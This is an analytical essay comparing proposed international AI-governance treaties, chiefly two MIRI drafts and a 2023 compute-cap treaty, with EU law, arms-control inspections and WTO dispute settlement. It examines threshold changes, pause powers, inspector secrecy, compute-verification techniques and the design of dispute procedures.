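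The EU's rules on company mergers combine implied consent with much firmer deadlines. The European Commission normally has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for a detailed one. If it misses the deadline, the merger may proceed. The Commission can pause the deadline when a company withholds information. Otherwise, the detailed review can be extended only by 15 working days if the companies offer concessions 55 or more working days into it, and by up to 20 more at the companies' request or with their agreement. Companies can also challenge a refusal in court. The ISIA could adopt similar time limits and keep its power to refuse a dangerous run.

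Scher and colleagues remove implied consent. In their draft, inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the training site and approve the run in writing. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes, with no deadline. This prevents either government from quietly approving its own companies' violations, but it also lets a Chinese inspector block a run in Texas for commercial reasons, or an American inspector block one in Shanghai. The threat of retaliation may keep these inspectors reasonable. France, however, would need both signatures for a run in Paris and could not retaliate against either government.

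### Pause orders and shutdowns

Under either draft, the agency can pause a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it considers the run safe. Neither draft defines "worrisome" or sets a deadline for the agency to review its decision. Some flexibility is reasonable, because nobody can list in advance every alarming thing an AI system might do. That uncertainty would also make it hard for a developer to prove that an order was mistaken.

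The ISIA can also pause a "class of training runs". If the council refused to extend the lower ban on day 30, the ISIA could pause every run above 10^23 FLOP on day 31 and get almost the same result with no expiry date. It would need some worrying evidence from its monitoring, but it would judge that evidence itself. A bar on reissuing emergency orders would achieve little unless it also covered pauses.

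The November draft has a stronger check, but only two countries can use it. The United States can veto a pause on a run in California, and China can veto one in Shenzhen. A pause in Brazil would end only if the CTB lifted it or one of those two governments intervened. In practice, the power to pause runs would mainly restrain countries without seats on the council.

Article VII of both drafts gives the agency an even broader power. If the agency decides that its methods cannot verify how a data centre uses its chips, the owner must switch them off. The owner may have done nothing wrong, because the trigger is a weakness in the agency's technology. The order could also affect centres that only run existing AI systems for customers. The drafters acknowledge that methods for verifying AI use are immature, so this could happen often in the early years. Article VII sets no time limit on this power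 either, but the agency must lead research into better methods, which might eventually let the owner switch the chips back on.

### Exemptions and permitted techniques

The September draft requires a two-thirds vote for exemptions, which is stricter than its rule for changing the training limits themselves. With all fifteen members voting, ten must agree to exempt one cancer-detection model from the 10^24 ban, but eight can raise the threshold to 10^25 for everyone if the director-general proposes it. A government that could not get ten votes for its exemption would have a reason to campaign for raising the limit, which is more dangerous. Requiring two thirds to raise a limit and a simple majority to lower one could fix this.

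The November draft lets the CTB grant exemptions without a council vote, although either founder can veto them. Neither draft requires exemptions to expire or caps the size of an exempted training run. The agency could therefore grant a carmaker an exemption for self-driving software and leave it in force for decades, even though the same amount of training might by then produce a far more capable system.

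Scher and colleagues also add an "AI Technique Whitelist", which the CTB writes and maintains. Training above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this list, and inspectors check the code against it. The list makes research bans easier to enforce, because an unfamiliar algorithm in a training run suggests that someone has carried out forbidden research. Inspectors only need to see that the algorithm is not on the list and don't have to judge how dangerous it is.

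But whoever writes the list decides which methods developers may use worldwide. For example, the CTB could include the methods of established American and Chinese laboratories and leave out a safer one from South Korea. The draft contains no procedure for developers to apply to add a technique, no criteria for accepting one, and no deadline for a reply. Until the CTB completes the first version of the list, no run above 10^22 FLOP could lawfully use any technique.

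The September draft has no such list, but its Research Controls division sorts restricted research into controlled and banned categories. Every member state sends a representative to this division, which may modify the categories or "interpret and clarify" them. Modifications by the Technical Secretariat must follow Article III, but interpretations apparently need no approval, so an official could ban a new line of research without consulting the council by calling the ban a clarification. The November draft reduces this risk by limiting the ban to research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and by expressly permitting work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

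### The presumption about intent

Both drafts presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Without this presumption, a government could insist that its illegal training run was only for weather forecasting, and other governments might spend months arguing about its intentions while the run finished.

The presumption is more troubling when one official can move the limits overnight. On day 0, the change put the hospitals' lawful run above the threshold. If they failed to stop it in time and had no new authorisation, the treaty would treat them as trying to build superintelligence, which states may counter with Protective Actions, including military force. The director-general can therefore expand the grounds for using force without a council vote. The definition gives the hospitals no way to prove that their model only reads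 X-rays.

The EU's AI Act also attaches a presumption to a compute threshold, but lets the company contest it. Under Article 52, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may submit evidence that the model does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the model remains subject to extra duties on testing, security and reporting. The MIRI drafts provide no such hearing, even though an air strike is far more severe than those duties. The drafts could add a hearing and a short grace period for runs already under way, and still require developers to stop in the meantime.

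### The 2023 treaty's undefined agency

Nobody could order the same cut on day 0 under the 2023 compute-cap treaty, at least until its members had created an agency. The member states would have to consider the cut at a review conference. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as algorithms improve, but his treaty specifies no majority for lowering them and has no amendment procedure. Under the general law of treaties, the states would have to agree on the change, and a state that refused would usually keep the old limit.

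Once an agency existed, it could adjust both thresholds with no thirty-day expiry or council approval, and decide for itself when to lift the ban. It would also research very powerful AI, so it would be judging whether its own work was good enough to continue, and even honest scientists might want to find that it was.

The treaty leaves the agency's organs and voting rules to later negotiations, which could add strong checks. But the treaty takes effect once only two states ratify it, and those two could begin designing the agency before most others join. A single sentence in Article VI could have required a vote of all member states before anyone lifted the ban.

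The treaty provides a way to act quickly without an agency. Under Article IV, each state must prepare and test plans to stop a dangerous training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. National authorities would quickly enforce a numerical limit that itself changes slowly. This arrangement gives international officials little power to abuse, but it fails if a government doesn't want to stop its own company.

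### How the EU limits delegated power

Under the *principle of conferral*, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties. The states keep all other powers, and only the states together can change the treaties. In 2000 the Court of Justice applied this principle to annul an EU law that banned most tobacco advertising. The EU had passed the law under its power to improve the common market, but the Court found that much of the ban did nothing to help trade. The EU therefore had to justify each part of a ban under that power. It passed a narrower ban in 2003, which the Court upheld.

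A separate rule limits what an EU institution may delegate to another body. It comes from a 1958 case in which the Italian steel company Meroni challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two organisations in Brussels run the levy scheme. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion over policy, because that would leave the real choices to officials who were never given responsibility for them.

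Later judges have applied *Meroni* less strictly. In 2014 the Court upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, during an emergency. The authority could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability and national regulators had not responded adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and each measure expired after three months unless the authority renewed it under the same conditions. An EU agency can therefore repeat an emergency order, but it has to justify the order again each time, and a court can review its reasons.

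The MIRI clauses would probably not meet even this relaxed standard. "Security risk" and "worrisome" behaviour are not objective criteria, and neither draft gives a court the power to annul the agency's orders. The drafters could make the criteria more objective by requiring evidence the agency will already have. Article XIII lets the agency test models trained within the limits, partly to learn whether the thresholds need revision. The drafters could, for example, require the director-general to show that models trained with 10^23 FLOP now pass tests that previously required 10^24 FLOP.

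The AI Act places more checks on threshold changes. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a *delegated act*, a measure that updates parts of a law without a full legislative process. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one blocks the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

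| Rules | Does a lower threshold apply on day 0? | Who can block it? | What if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 MIRI draft | Yes | Council, by withholding approval | Old limit returns on day 31 |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | Yes | United States or China | Old limit returns on day 31 |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, before an agency exists | No | Any state, at least for itself | Old limit stays |
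| EU AI Act | No | Parliament or Council of the EU | New threshold applies after three months |

The Commission can, without waiting, classify an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it. The AI Act therefore allows quick decisions about individual models but requires slower ones about the general rule, while the MIRI drafts allow quick decisions about both. The harms each set of rules is meant to prevent justify part of this difference. The MIRI drafts are based on the belief that one illegal training run could end civilisation, which is an unlikely result of a company escaping the AI Act's extra duties for three months.

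### Whether speed requires delegation

The drafters' main argument for giving technical staff so much power is that AI changes faster than governments negotiate. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accept that world leaders may hesitate to delegate this much, but add that technical experts may not trust politicians to settle difficult technical questions or keep up with the field. The notes also acknowledge that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little public benefit.

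Average progress is too slow to justify emergency orders. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about 9% in thirty days. Lowering the ban's threshold tenfold would offset about two years of such progress, which leaves plenty of time for a vote.

Sudden breakthroughs are a better reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of average progress from one invention, and another might come with little warning. At the drafters' assumed speed, a company with 1,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 12 days.

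But the agency can prevent that run without lowering the ban overnight, because it can already delay or refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. For runs already under way, the drafters could widen the pause clause to cover newly discovered methods. Emergency powers would be more useful below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need not report anything and 16 chips can finish a run in a week. If a breakthrough made such small runs dangerous, the agency would have to extend monitoring quickly, but orders at that scale would also affect the most universities and small companies.

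Even then, thirty days is longer than the drafters' timetable requires. The September council must vote on a disputed change after 24 hours without consensus, and both drafts give a state accused of a violation five days to explain itself. A council working at this pace could review an emergency order within a week. But its members might want longer to study the evidence, and a deadlock would restore the higher limit while the danger remained. The drafters would regard that mistake as possibly irreversible, whereas the hospitals would lose only a month's work. This is a good reason to let the director-general tighten limits temporarily, but not to let the same official loosen them or keep a run on hold indefinitely.

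The September notes suggest a better arrangement, which the drafters did not adopt. Each definition could have its own procedure for changes, depending on how much it affects people and how urgently technology might require an update. The director-general could then extend monitoring immediately for a week, while a lower ban would need a council vote and a higher one would need a two-thirds majority.

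## Limits on inspectors and protection of secrets

An agency can enforce a limit on training only if inspectors check what data centres are doing, and those inspectors will see secrets that rival governments and companies want. Both MIRI drafts restrict who may inspect, how often they may visit and what they may pass on. The September draft has few rules on what inspectors may look at once inside, and under the November draft, nearly everything they learn goes to the United States and China.

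### What an inspector could take

A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing in an AI data centre. At one byte each, a trillion weights make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A government that stole the file could also remove any safeguards by training the model further.

An inspector can steal secrets from training code by memorizing them. A better way to mix data or schedule updates may take only a few lines to describe, so an inspector who has read those lines can write them down after leaving. Bag searches and laptop bans don't prevent this kind of theft.

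Training data can contain other people's secrets. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention health records, classified data, trade secrets and banking data. For example, inspectors checking a hospital's diagnostic model might see patients' scans.

A visit also reveals details of the building's power supply, cooling and network that would help someone plan a cyberattack or an air strike. Verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

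### A challenge inspection step by step

Suppose Japan suspects that a company near São Paulo is secretly training a model above the limit. Under Article X of the September draft, any member state may request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can also act without a request, based on analysis by the ISIA's Information Consolidation division, which collects intelligence from member states. The ISIA needs "credible information about dangerous AI activities", but the article doesn't define "credible" or give Brazil a right to see the evidence. Japan may have good reasons to hide how it found out, so the council could vote on a claim that Brazil cannot rebut.

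The council may ask for more information, drop the matter or propose an inspection. Article III's voting rule is ambiguous, but Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests that Japan needs eight votes even if only ten members attend.

Brazil must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from the ISIA or any member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site, and the article doesn't exclude Japanese officials. These searches work well for hardware, because nobody can remove thousands of servers unnoticed in a day, but badly for data. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the company could send a one-terabyte model abroad in under 15 minutes.

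The inspectors are ISIA officials whom both Japan and Brazil have approved. Brazil can reject someone it suspects of working for Japanese intelligence, but it could also stall by rejecting everyone, and the article has no rule for breaking the deadlock. If the council started the inspection itself, there would be no accuser, so Brazil alone would approve the team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states object in advance to inspectors on a standing list, and a state cannot remove anyone from the team after receiving notice of an inspection.

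Inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect Brazil's sensitive information and report to the council only what is pertinent to the treaty. This is a good principle, but Article X does not specify what inspectors may open, photograph or copy, and Brazil has no right to check the report for secrets before the council reads it.

The ISIA may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The council can change this limit by majority vote, so eight members who want a twenty-first inspection can first raise the cap. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and neither government could raise the number alone. The ISIA's cap would protect Brazil better if raising it took two thirds of the council. The cap is also the same for every country, though 20 inspections a year would be a heavy burden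 for a country with three data centres and would cover only a small part of the American industry.

### Starting an inspection or stopping one

Article X reverses the voting rule of its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

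If the ISIA used the convention's rule, 12 of its 15 members would have to vote against Japan's request to stop it. Four members could let it proceed by not opposing it, whereas Article X requires eight to support it. The convention's rule favours catching violators, even if some inspections prove unjustified. The ISIA's rule protects states from baseless accusations, but lets a violator escape inspection if eight members vote no or stay away. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, a single American or Chinese vote against an inspection is enough to block it.

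The convention makes inspections easy to start but protects the inspected state in two ways. It gives that state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and then up to 108 hours before it must let the inspectors inside the perimeter. After the inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and may make it pay some of the costs. Article X has no such penalty, so Japan would lose only some goodwill by making a baseless request.

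No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025, 28 years after it took effect, although the United States had publicly accused Russia, Syria and Iran of breaking it. An automatic right to inspections therefore doesn't necessarily lead to many abusive requests, but it also doesn't catch cheats if nobody uses it. An accuser risks a retaliatory inspection, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Governments might request inspections more readily under an AI treaty, since a day inside a rival's best laboratory could be worth far more than a day inside most chemical plants.

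Powerful states can also weaken the duty to admit inspectors through their own laws. In 1998 the US Congress authorised the president to refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, though the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception.

### Who receives the information

Under the September draft, the Information Consolidation division must take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. The ISIA keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give all members enough information to judge the violation for themselves. If the violation involved a new and dangerous training method, the ISIA might have to explain that method to nearly two hundred governments.

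Article XIII contains a much wider exception. The director-general may release "detailed information" to member states or the public if he or she judges that this "may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. The director-general does not need a council vote or have to warn the owner first. Another paragraph of the article bars states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but the draft does not specify which paragraph prevails.

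This power has a sensible purpose, which is to let the director-general alert the world if tests showed that a model was close to escaping human control and the council was deadlocked. But a warning rarely needs to include code, and publishing the details of a dangerous method could help other people use it. The drafters recognise the tension with their secrecy rules and reply that the IAEA's duty of confidentiality has not stopped it from publishing regular reports. But the IAEA has much less freedom to publish than the ISIA would. Its standard inspection agreement lets it publish summarised information about a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The ISIA could have a similar rule, with a one-day vote for emergencies.

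Scher and colleagues set stricter rules for conduct on site. Both drafts give agency staff supervised access to training data, with logs and protections against copying, and the November draft also bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from the training site. This ban appears in Article IV, which covers declared training runs, but Article X doesn't repeat it for challenge inspections, where the two sides are likely to distrust each other most.

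The November rules are far looser, however, once information reaches the CTB. The CTB shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Article X also requires it to give both everything it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance, including inspection results, and forbids it to filter or withhold any of it.

The draft could give the United States and China access to a French company's model. The CTB may request checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, including the final version. Article XIII prevents other states from gaining access to the model without the company's consent, but Article X requires the CTB to withhold nothing from the United States and China. The draft does not resolve this conflict, and France would get no American or Chinese models in return.

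Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China will each insist on verification based on their own analysis. Their concern is reasonable, because a technical body that could filter evidence could also hide a violation. But the CTB could share chip counts, logs and test results with both countries while leaving the weights and code at the training site, where American and Chinese inspectors must already approve the run in person.

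Miotti's 2023 compute-cap treaty postpones most of these questions. Its members promise to negotiate a protocol for investigations by "independent evaluators", and its preamble supports research into privacy-preserving monitoring. The treaty does not bind the evaluators to secrecy, though it already requires members to report where their large concentrations of chips are.

### UNSCOM and the use of inspectors as spies

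The November draft also makes it hard to separate inspectors from intelligence officers. It requires only that both sides approve the inspectors, whereas the September draft requires a team of ISIA officials. It also has states carry out inspections with their own capabilities, "including intelligence community resources". The United Nations tried a similar mixture of inspection and intelligence work in Iraq in the 1990s.

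The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of its weapons work, so UNSCOM borrowed staff and intelligence from other governments. With their help it achieved a great deal, including getting Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme.

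The governments that helped UNSCOM also used it for their own purposes. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it for three years to listen to the Iraqi military without telling the commission. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The targets included Saddam Hussein's security forces as well as suspected weapons sites.

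Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it refused to let them return. The spying was only part of the reason for the breakdown, since Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years before anyone proved the accusation. But the spying gave Iraq a real grievance to cite, and no UN weapons inspectors under the Security Council's mandate worked there again until November 2002. By then the Council had replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose staff worked for the UN instead of their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted inspectors to receive intelligence from governments but give them none.

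The September draft comes fairly close to Blix's rule. The November draft openly requires information to travel in both directions, so a country would at least know the terms before joining. The risk of military use is also similar to that in Iraq, because both drafts allow Protective Actions against sites that the inspectors may have visited. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cite the 1998 air strikes as a precedent for such actions. If a government expects inspectors' floor plans to reach a foreign air force, it has a reason to keep the inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide.

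### Managed access

*Managed access* lets an inspected state shield secrets unrelated to the inspection while inspectors carry out their checks. The IAEA's version is in the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states can add to their basic inspection agreement. Under it, inspectors can visit further locations without a council vote, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for buildings on a site where they are already working.

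Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons. The IAEA and the state then agree on arrangements, which must still allow the IAEA to do whatever is necessary for "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can therefore cover a machine, but it must give inspectors another way to check for undeclared material or activities.

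Brazil reached an arrangement of this kind in 2004, although it has never signed the protocol. It had put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende uranium plant to hide their design. After months of negotiation, the IAEA agreed to inspect the pipes and valves around the centrifuges without a full view of the centrifuges. Its inspectors needed to account for the uranium entering and leaving the plant, which they could do without knowing how the centrifuges worked.

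The MIRI drafts have a loosely similar rule. Article VII lets the agency monitor data centres in different ways, so a military site might have more automatic sensors and fewer foreign visitors. But the agency chooses the method, and the inspected state has no right to ask for protection. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. India would probably see it that way if an American army data centre got cameras while an Indian company got a team of foreign inspectors. Adding the protocol's Article 7 to both drafts would give every state the same right to ask for protection, and would set a minimum that inspectors must be able to check.

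Managed access is harder in a data centre than in a uranium plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspected states cover equipment and log off computers, but in an AI inspection the computer is usually what inspectors need to examine. To tell whether a training run uses a banned method, someone or something has to examine the code.

Arms-control experts solved a similar problem by measuring one revealing property. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. The paper adds that no comparable method exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. Checking how much computation a company has used is easier, and several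 research groups are developing ways to do it without exposing the model.

### Checking a computation without reading it

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to examine whether the electric current flowing into a chip can confirm what its owner claims to be running. A reading of this current reveals far less than a copy of the code would. But measurements on one type of chip in a test setup don't establish that the method would work in a data centre with thousands of chips and an owner who is trying to cheat.

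Another approach uses a device that computes a *hash* of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre through its cables, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash alone.

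The company stores its data and gives the inspectors only hashes of it. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data produces the same hashes and rerun the declared work. The inspectors learn whether the company's account was true without seeing its data.

Inspectors do not need to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is. When only one in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance. Random checks therefore catch widespread cheating much more easily than a single well-hidden transfer.

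The device also has to stop either side from misusing it. A company could hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in the technical labels attached to each packet, so the device evens out the timing and rewrites the labels with random numbers that both sides help generate. To keep inspectors from stealing data, a passive splitter gives the company a copy of the light signal that carries the hashes to the inspectors. The company can use this copy to confirm that nothing else is leaving, and neither side has to trust a processor built by the other.

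This is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The device would only make the results of a secret training run harder to smuggle out, and would not directly detect the run. The secure facility would need its own method for rerunning work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one for training, in which a protected processor loads a saved stage of the run, confirms that it matches hashes recorded at the time, repeats the next steps and checks that the results match within a small tolerance.

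In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, so both sides had real commercial secrets to protect. They used a *secure enclave*, a protected processor that encrypts everything in its memory and produces a signed record of the software it is running. Google and the evaluators could each check that record before sending anything in. The evaluators received overall scores but not the model's weights, and Google did not see the questions. In a smaller trial in 2024, the British AI safety institute and Anthropic used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

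An AI agency could use such an enclave for the model tests in Article XIII, instead of asking companies for copies of their models. But the enclave is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude to break it. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. That may be acceptable to an industry consortium, but China would have to trust American processors, and the United States would be unlikely to accept Chinese ones. The pilot also tested how a model behaves, which does not reveal how much computation was used to train it.

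Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of verification, including chip features, network taps and power sensors. They think cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and intelligence work need less preparation but depend on people telling the truth or failing to hide it. Physical inspections are also ready to use, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates even remote video walkthroughs of data centres as relatively invasive.

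An agency founded soon would depend heavily on human inspectors, who see more than other verification methods reveal. The MIRI draft calls for verification to be "narrowly scoped when possible", but only in a footnote. If Article VII required the agency to use the least revealing method that is sufficient, a company could refuse to hand over its model weights when a reading of its power use would be enough.

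## Disputes between states and the question of a court

When inspectors report a violation, the accused government may deny it, and someone has to decide who is right. The procedures in the drafts range from negotiation between the two governments to a ruling by a new international court. Both MIRI drafts give the decision to the Executive Council, the same body that orders challenge inspections.

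### Who would decide

Miotti's 2023 compute-cap treaty leaves disputes to the governments involved. Under Article XII, they consult each other and then use negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice", in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Article 33 lists mediation, arbitration and courts among those means, but both sides have to agree on one. If Canada accused Russia of training a model with 10^25 FLOP, Russia could refuse everything except talks, which would have no deadline. Canada could also take its suspicion to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

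Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a protocol on AI safety could create an "adjudicator", separate from the political council, to decide disputes between states. It would also hear cases from countries whose own laws are inadequate, such as those with no rules on who pays when an AI system does damage. The adjudicator would apply existing international law and any new legal frameworks adopted by the council, but it could only recommend penalties to the council. The council could therefore rewrite the law before a case or ignore the finding afterwards. The proposal does not explain how states would choose the judges or whether the loser could appeal.

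*A Narrow Path* also proposes a tribunal, but negotiators would still have to write the rules for either court.

The September MIRI draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a complete dispute procedure but no court. Under Article XI, any member state may raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to rule.

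A council that finds a violation can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, call for sanctions, recommend Protective Actions, or make the state give up AI hardware. An order to surrender 10,000 H100 chips would cost the owner about $300 million, at roughly $30,000 each. Article XI does not mention compensation, set a standard of proof, or require the council to publish its reasons. It guarantees the accused state only one chance to respond, the five-day reply.

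### When the accused sits on the council

Suppose Brazil, which has no seat on the council, accuses the United States of conducting a secret training run in Texas. The United States replies within five days that the site only serves existing models. Brazil doesn't believe this and asks the council to rule. As with challenge inspections, no rule requires the United States to abstain, so it can vote on its own case.

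The accused state's vote makes a difference only when an even number of members attend. When all fifteen attend, Brazil needs eight of the other fourteen votes whether or not the United States takes part, because eight is the majority of both fifteen and fourteen. At a meeting of ten, Brazil needs six of the other nine votes if the United States takes part and five if it does not. If Brazil also had a seat, its vote would cancel the American one, and excluding both would never change how many votes Brazil needed from the rest.

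The United States would gain more from attending the discussion. It could learn which governments had supplied evidence and help decide what documents to request from the Technical Secretariat. If exactly ten members were present, it could also leave and deprive the council of its quorum. A useful rule would exclude the accused state from the discussion as well as the vote, and lower the quorum by one for that case.

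The UN Charter already contains a rule of this kind. Under Article 27, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. Permanent members have largely ignored this duty for decades, often by denying that the matter is a "dispute". The ISIA would need someone other than the accused state to decide when such a rule applies.

Article XI is nearly the same in the November draft by Scher and colleagues, but the United States could almost certainly block Brazil's complaint with its veto on the two-member council. No voting rule would give either member an impartial hearing. If the United States had to stand aside, for example, China would be the only judge of its main rival.

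### Who reviews the ruling

Neither draft lets the losing state appeal. In the September draft, the conference of all members considers compliance matters that the council reports to it, but Article III does not give the conference power to overturn a ruling. The November draft has no such conference.

A state with a complaint about the agency itself is in an even weaker position. If an ISIA inspector sold a Brazilian company's secrets, Brazil could raise a concern about how the agency was carrying out the treaty. But Article XI's deadlines apply only to an accused state, so the agency would not have to reply within five days. The council would then decide whether the staff it supervises had done wrong. If Brazil objected to an order from the council, the council would be judging its own conduct.

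The drafters took much of Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they left out its provisions for using an outside court. Under Article XIV of the convention, two governments can agree to take their dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for cases between states. The convention's council can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises it. These powers are modest, since one government can refuse to go to court and an advisory opinion is not binding, but they let judges from outside the agency examine what it has done.

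The IAEA's standard inspection agreement goes further for ordinary disagreements, allowing a state or the agency to demand arbitration over what the agreement means. Each picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side refuses to appoint anyone, the president of the ICJ can do so after 30 days. But the agreement excludes the most serious question from arbitration, whether the Board was right to find that it could not verify the state's nuclear material. This exception could serve as a precedent for letting a political council decide accusations of cheating, as the MIRI draft does, but not for leaving out arbitration altogether.

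### The case for fast rulings

According to the drafters' notes, the short deadlines in Article XI are meant to prevent military action. The drafters hope the procedure is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for replies, but the drafters allow five and think even that may be too long. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the November agreement also presents dispute resolution as one alternative to military conflict.

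Delay is a serious argument against an ordinary court. An international trade case usually takes more than a year. In that time, at the chip speed the drafters assume, a company with 1,000 H100s could complete about 30 training runs of 10^24 FLOP. A government that believed one of those runs might cause human extinction would not wait for a ruling.

But Article XI is slower than the notes imply. It sets deadlines for the accused state but none for the council's ruling. Article III requires a vote after 24 hours without consensus, but it doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin, and the Technical Secretariat has no deadline for compiling documents. A well-run council could decide Brazil's complaint in about a week, but one with many allies of the accused state could spend months gathering evidence. Under the November draft, Brazil would get no ruling at all if the United States and China disagreed.

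Some orders also need speed more than others. The council could halt a suspicious run within days and let the developer restart it if the suspicion proved wrong. An order to destroy chips or move them abroad would be much harder to reverse. The drafters could let the council order a temporary halt and have independent judges decide within, say, 60 days whether the owner must give up the hardware. The halt would contain the danger if it stayed in force during the case.

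### How the WTO's court worked

The WTO is the best evidence of what happens when powerful states accept a compulsory court. Under the trade system that preceded it, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, because every member had to agree to adopt it. Under the WTO's rules, which took effect in 1995, members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so adoption is almost automatic.

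At the WTO, a government with a complaint first asks for talks. If these fail after 60 days, it can demand a panel of three trade experts, and the accused government can delay the panel by only one meeting. Citizens of the disputing countries cannot sit on the panel unless both sides agree. If the two sides do not agree on the panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them. The accused government therefore cannot avoid a case by refusing to cooperate, as Russia could under the 2023 compute-cap treaty.

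The losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members with four-year terms. Three of them heard each case. They considered only points of law, and under the rules they had at most 90 days.

Small countries could win in this system. In 2005 Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, defeated the United States in the Appellate Body over American restrictions on online gambling. The United States never fully complied, but it had no veto over the ruling, as it would have had under the November MIRI draft.

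### How the United States stopped the appeals

The WTO's founders applied the new adoption rule to rulings but still required all members to agree on each new Appellate Body judge. Any one member could therefore keep a seat empty.

The United States complained for years that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers. Many of its complaints concerned duties on *dumping*, the sale of goods abroad for less than they sell for at home. American officials calculated these duties by zeroing, which counted sales below the home price but ignored the offsetting effect of sales above it. This often raised the duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, and the United States replied that the judges had invented a ban it had never agreed to. It also objected that appeals overran the 90-day limit, that judges finished cases after their terms had ended, and that they treated their own past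 decisions as binding.

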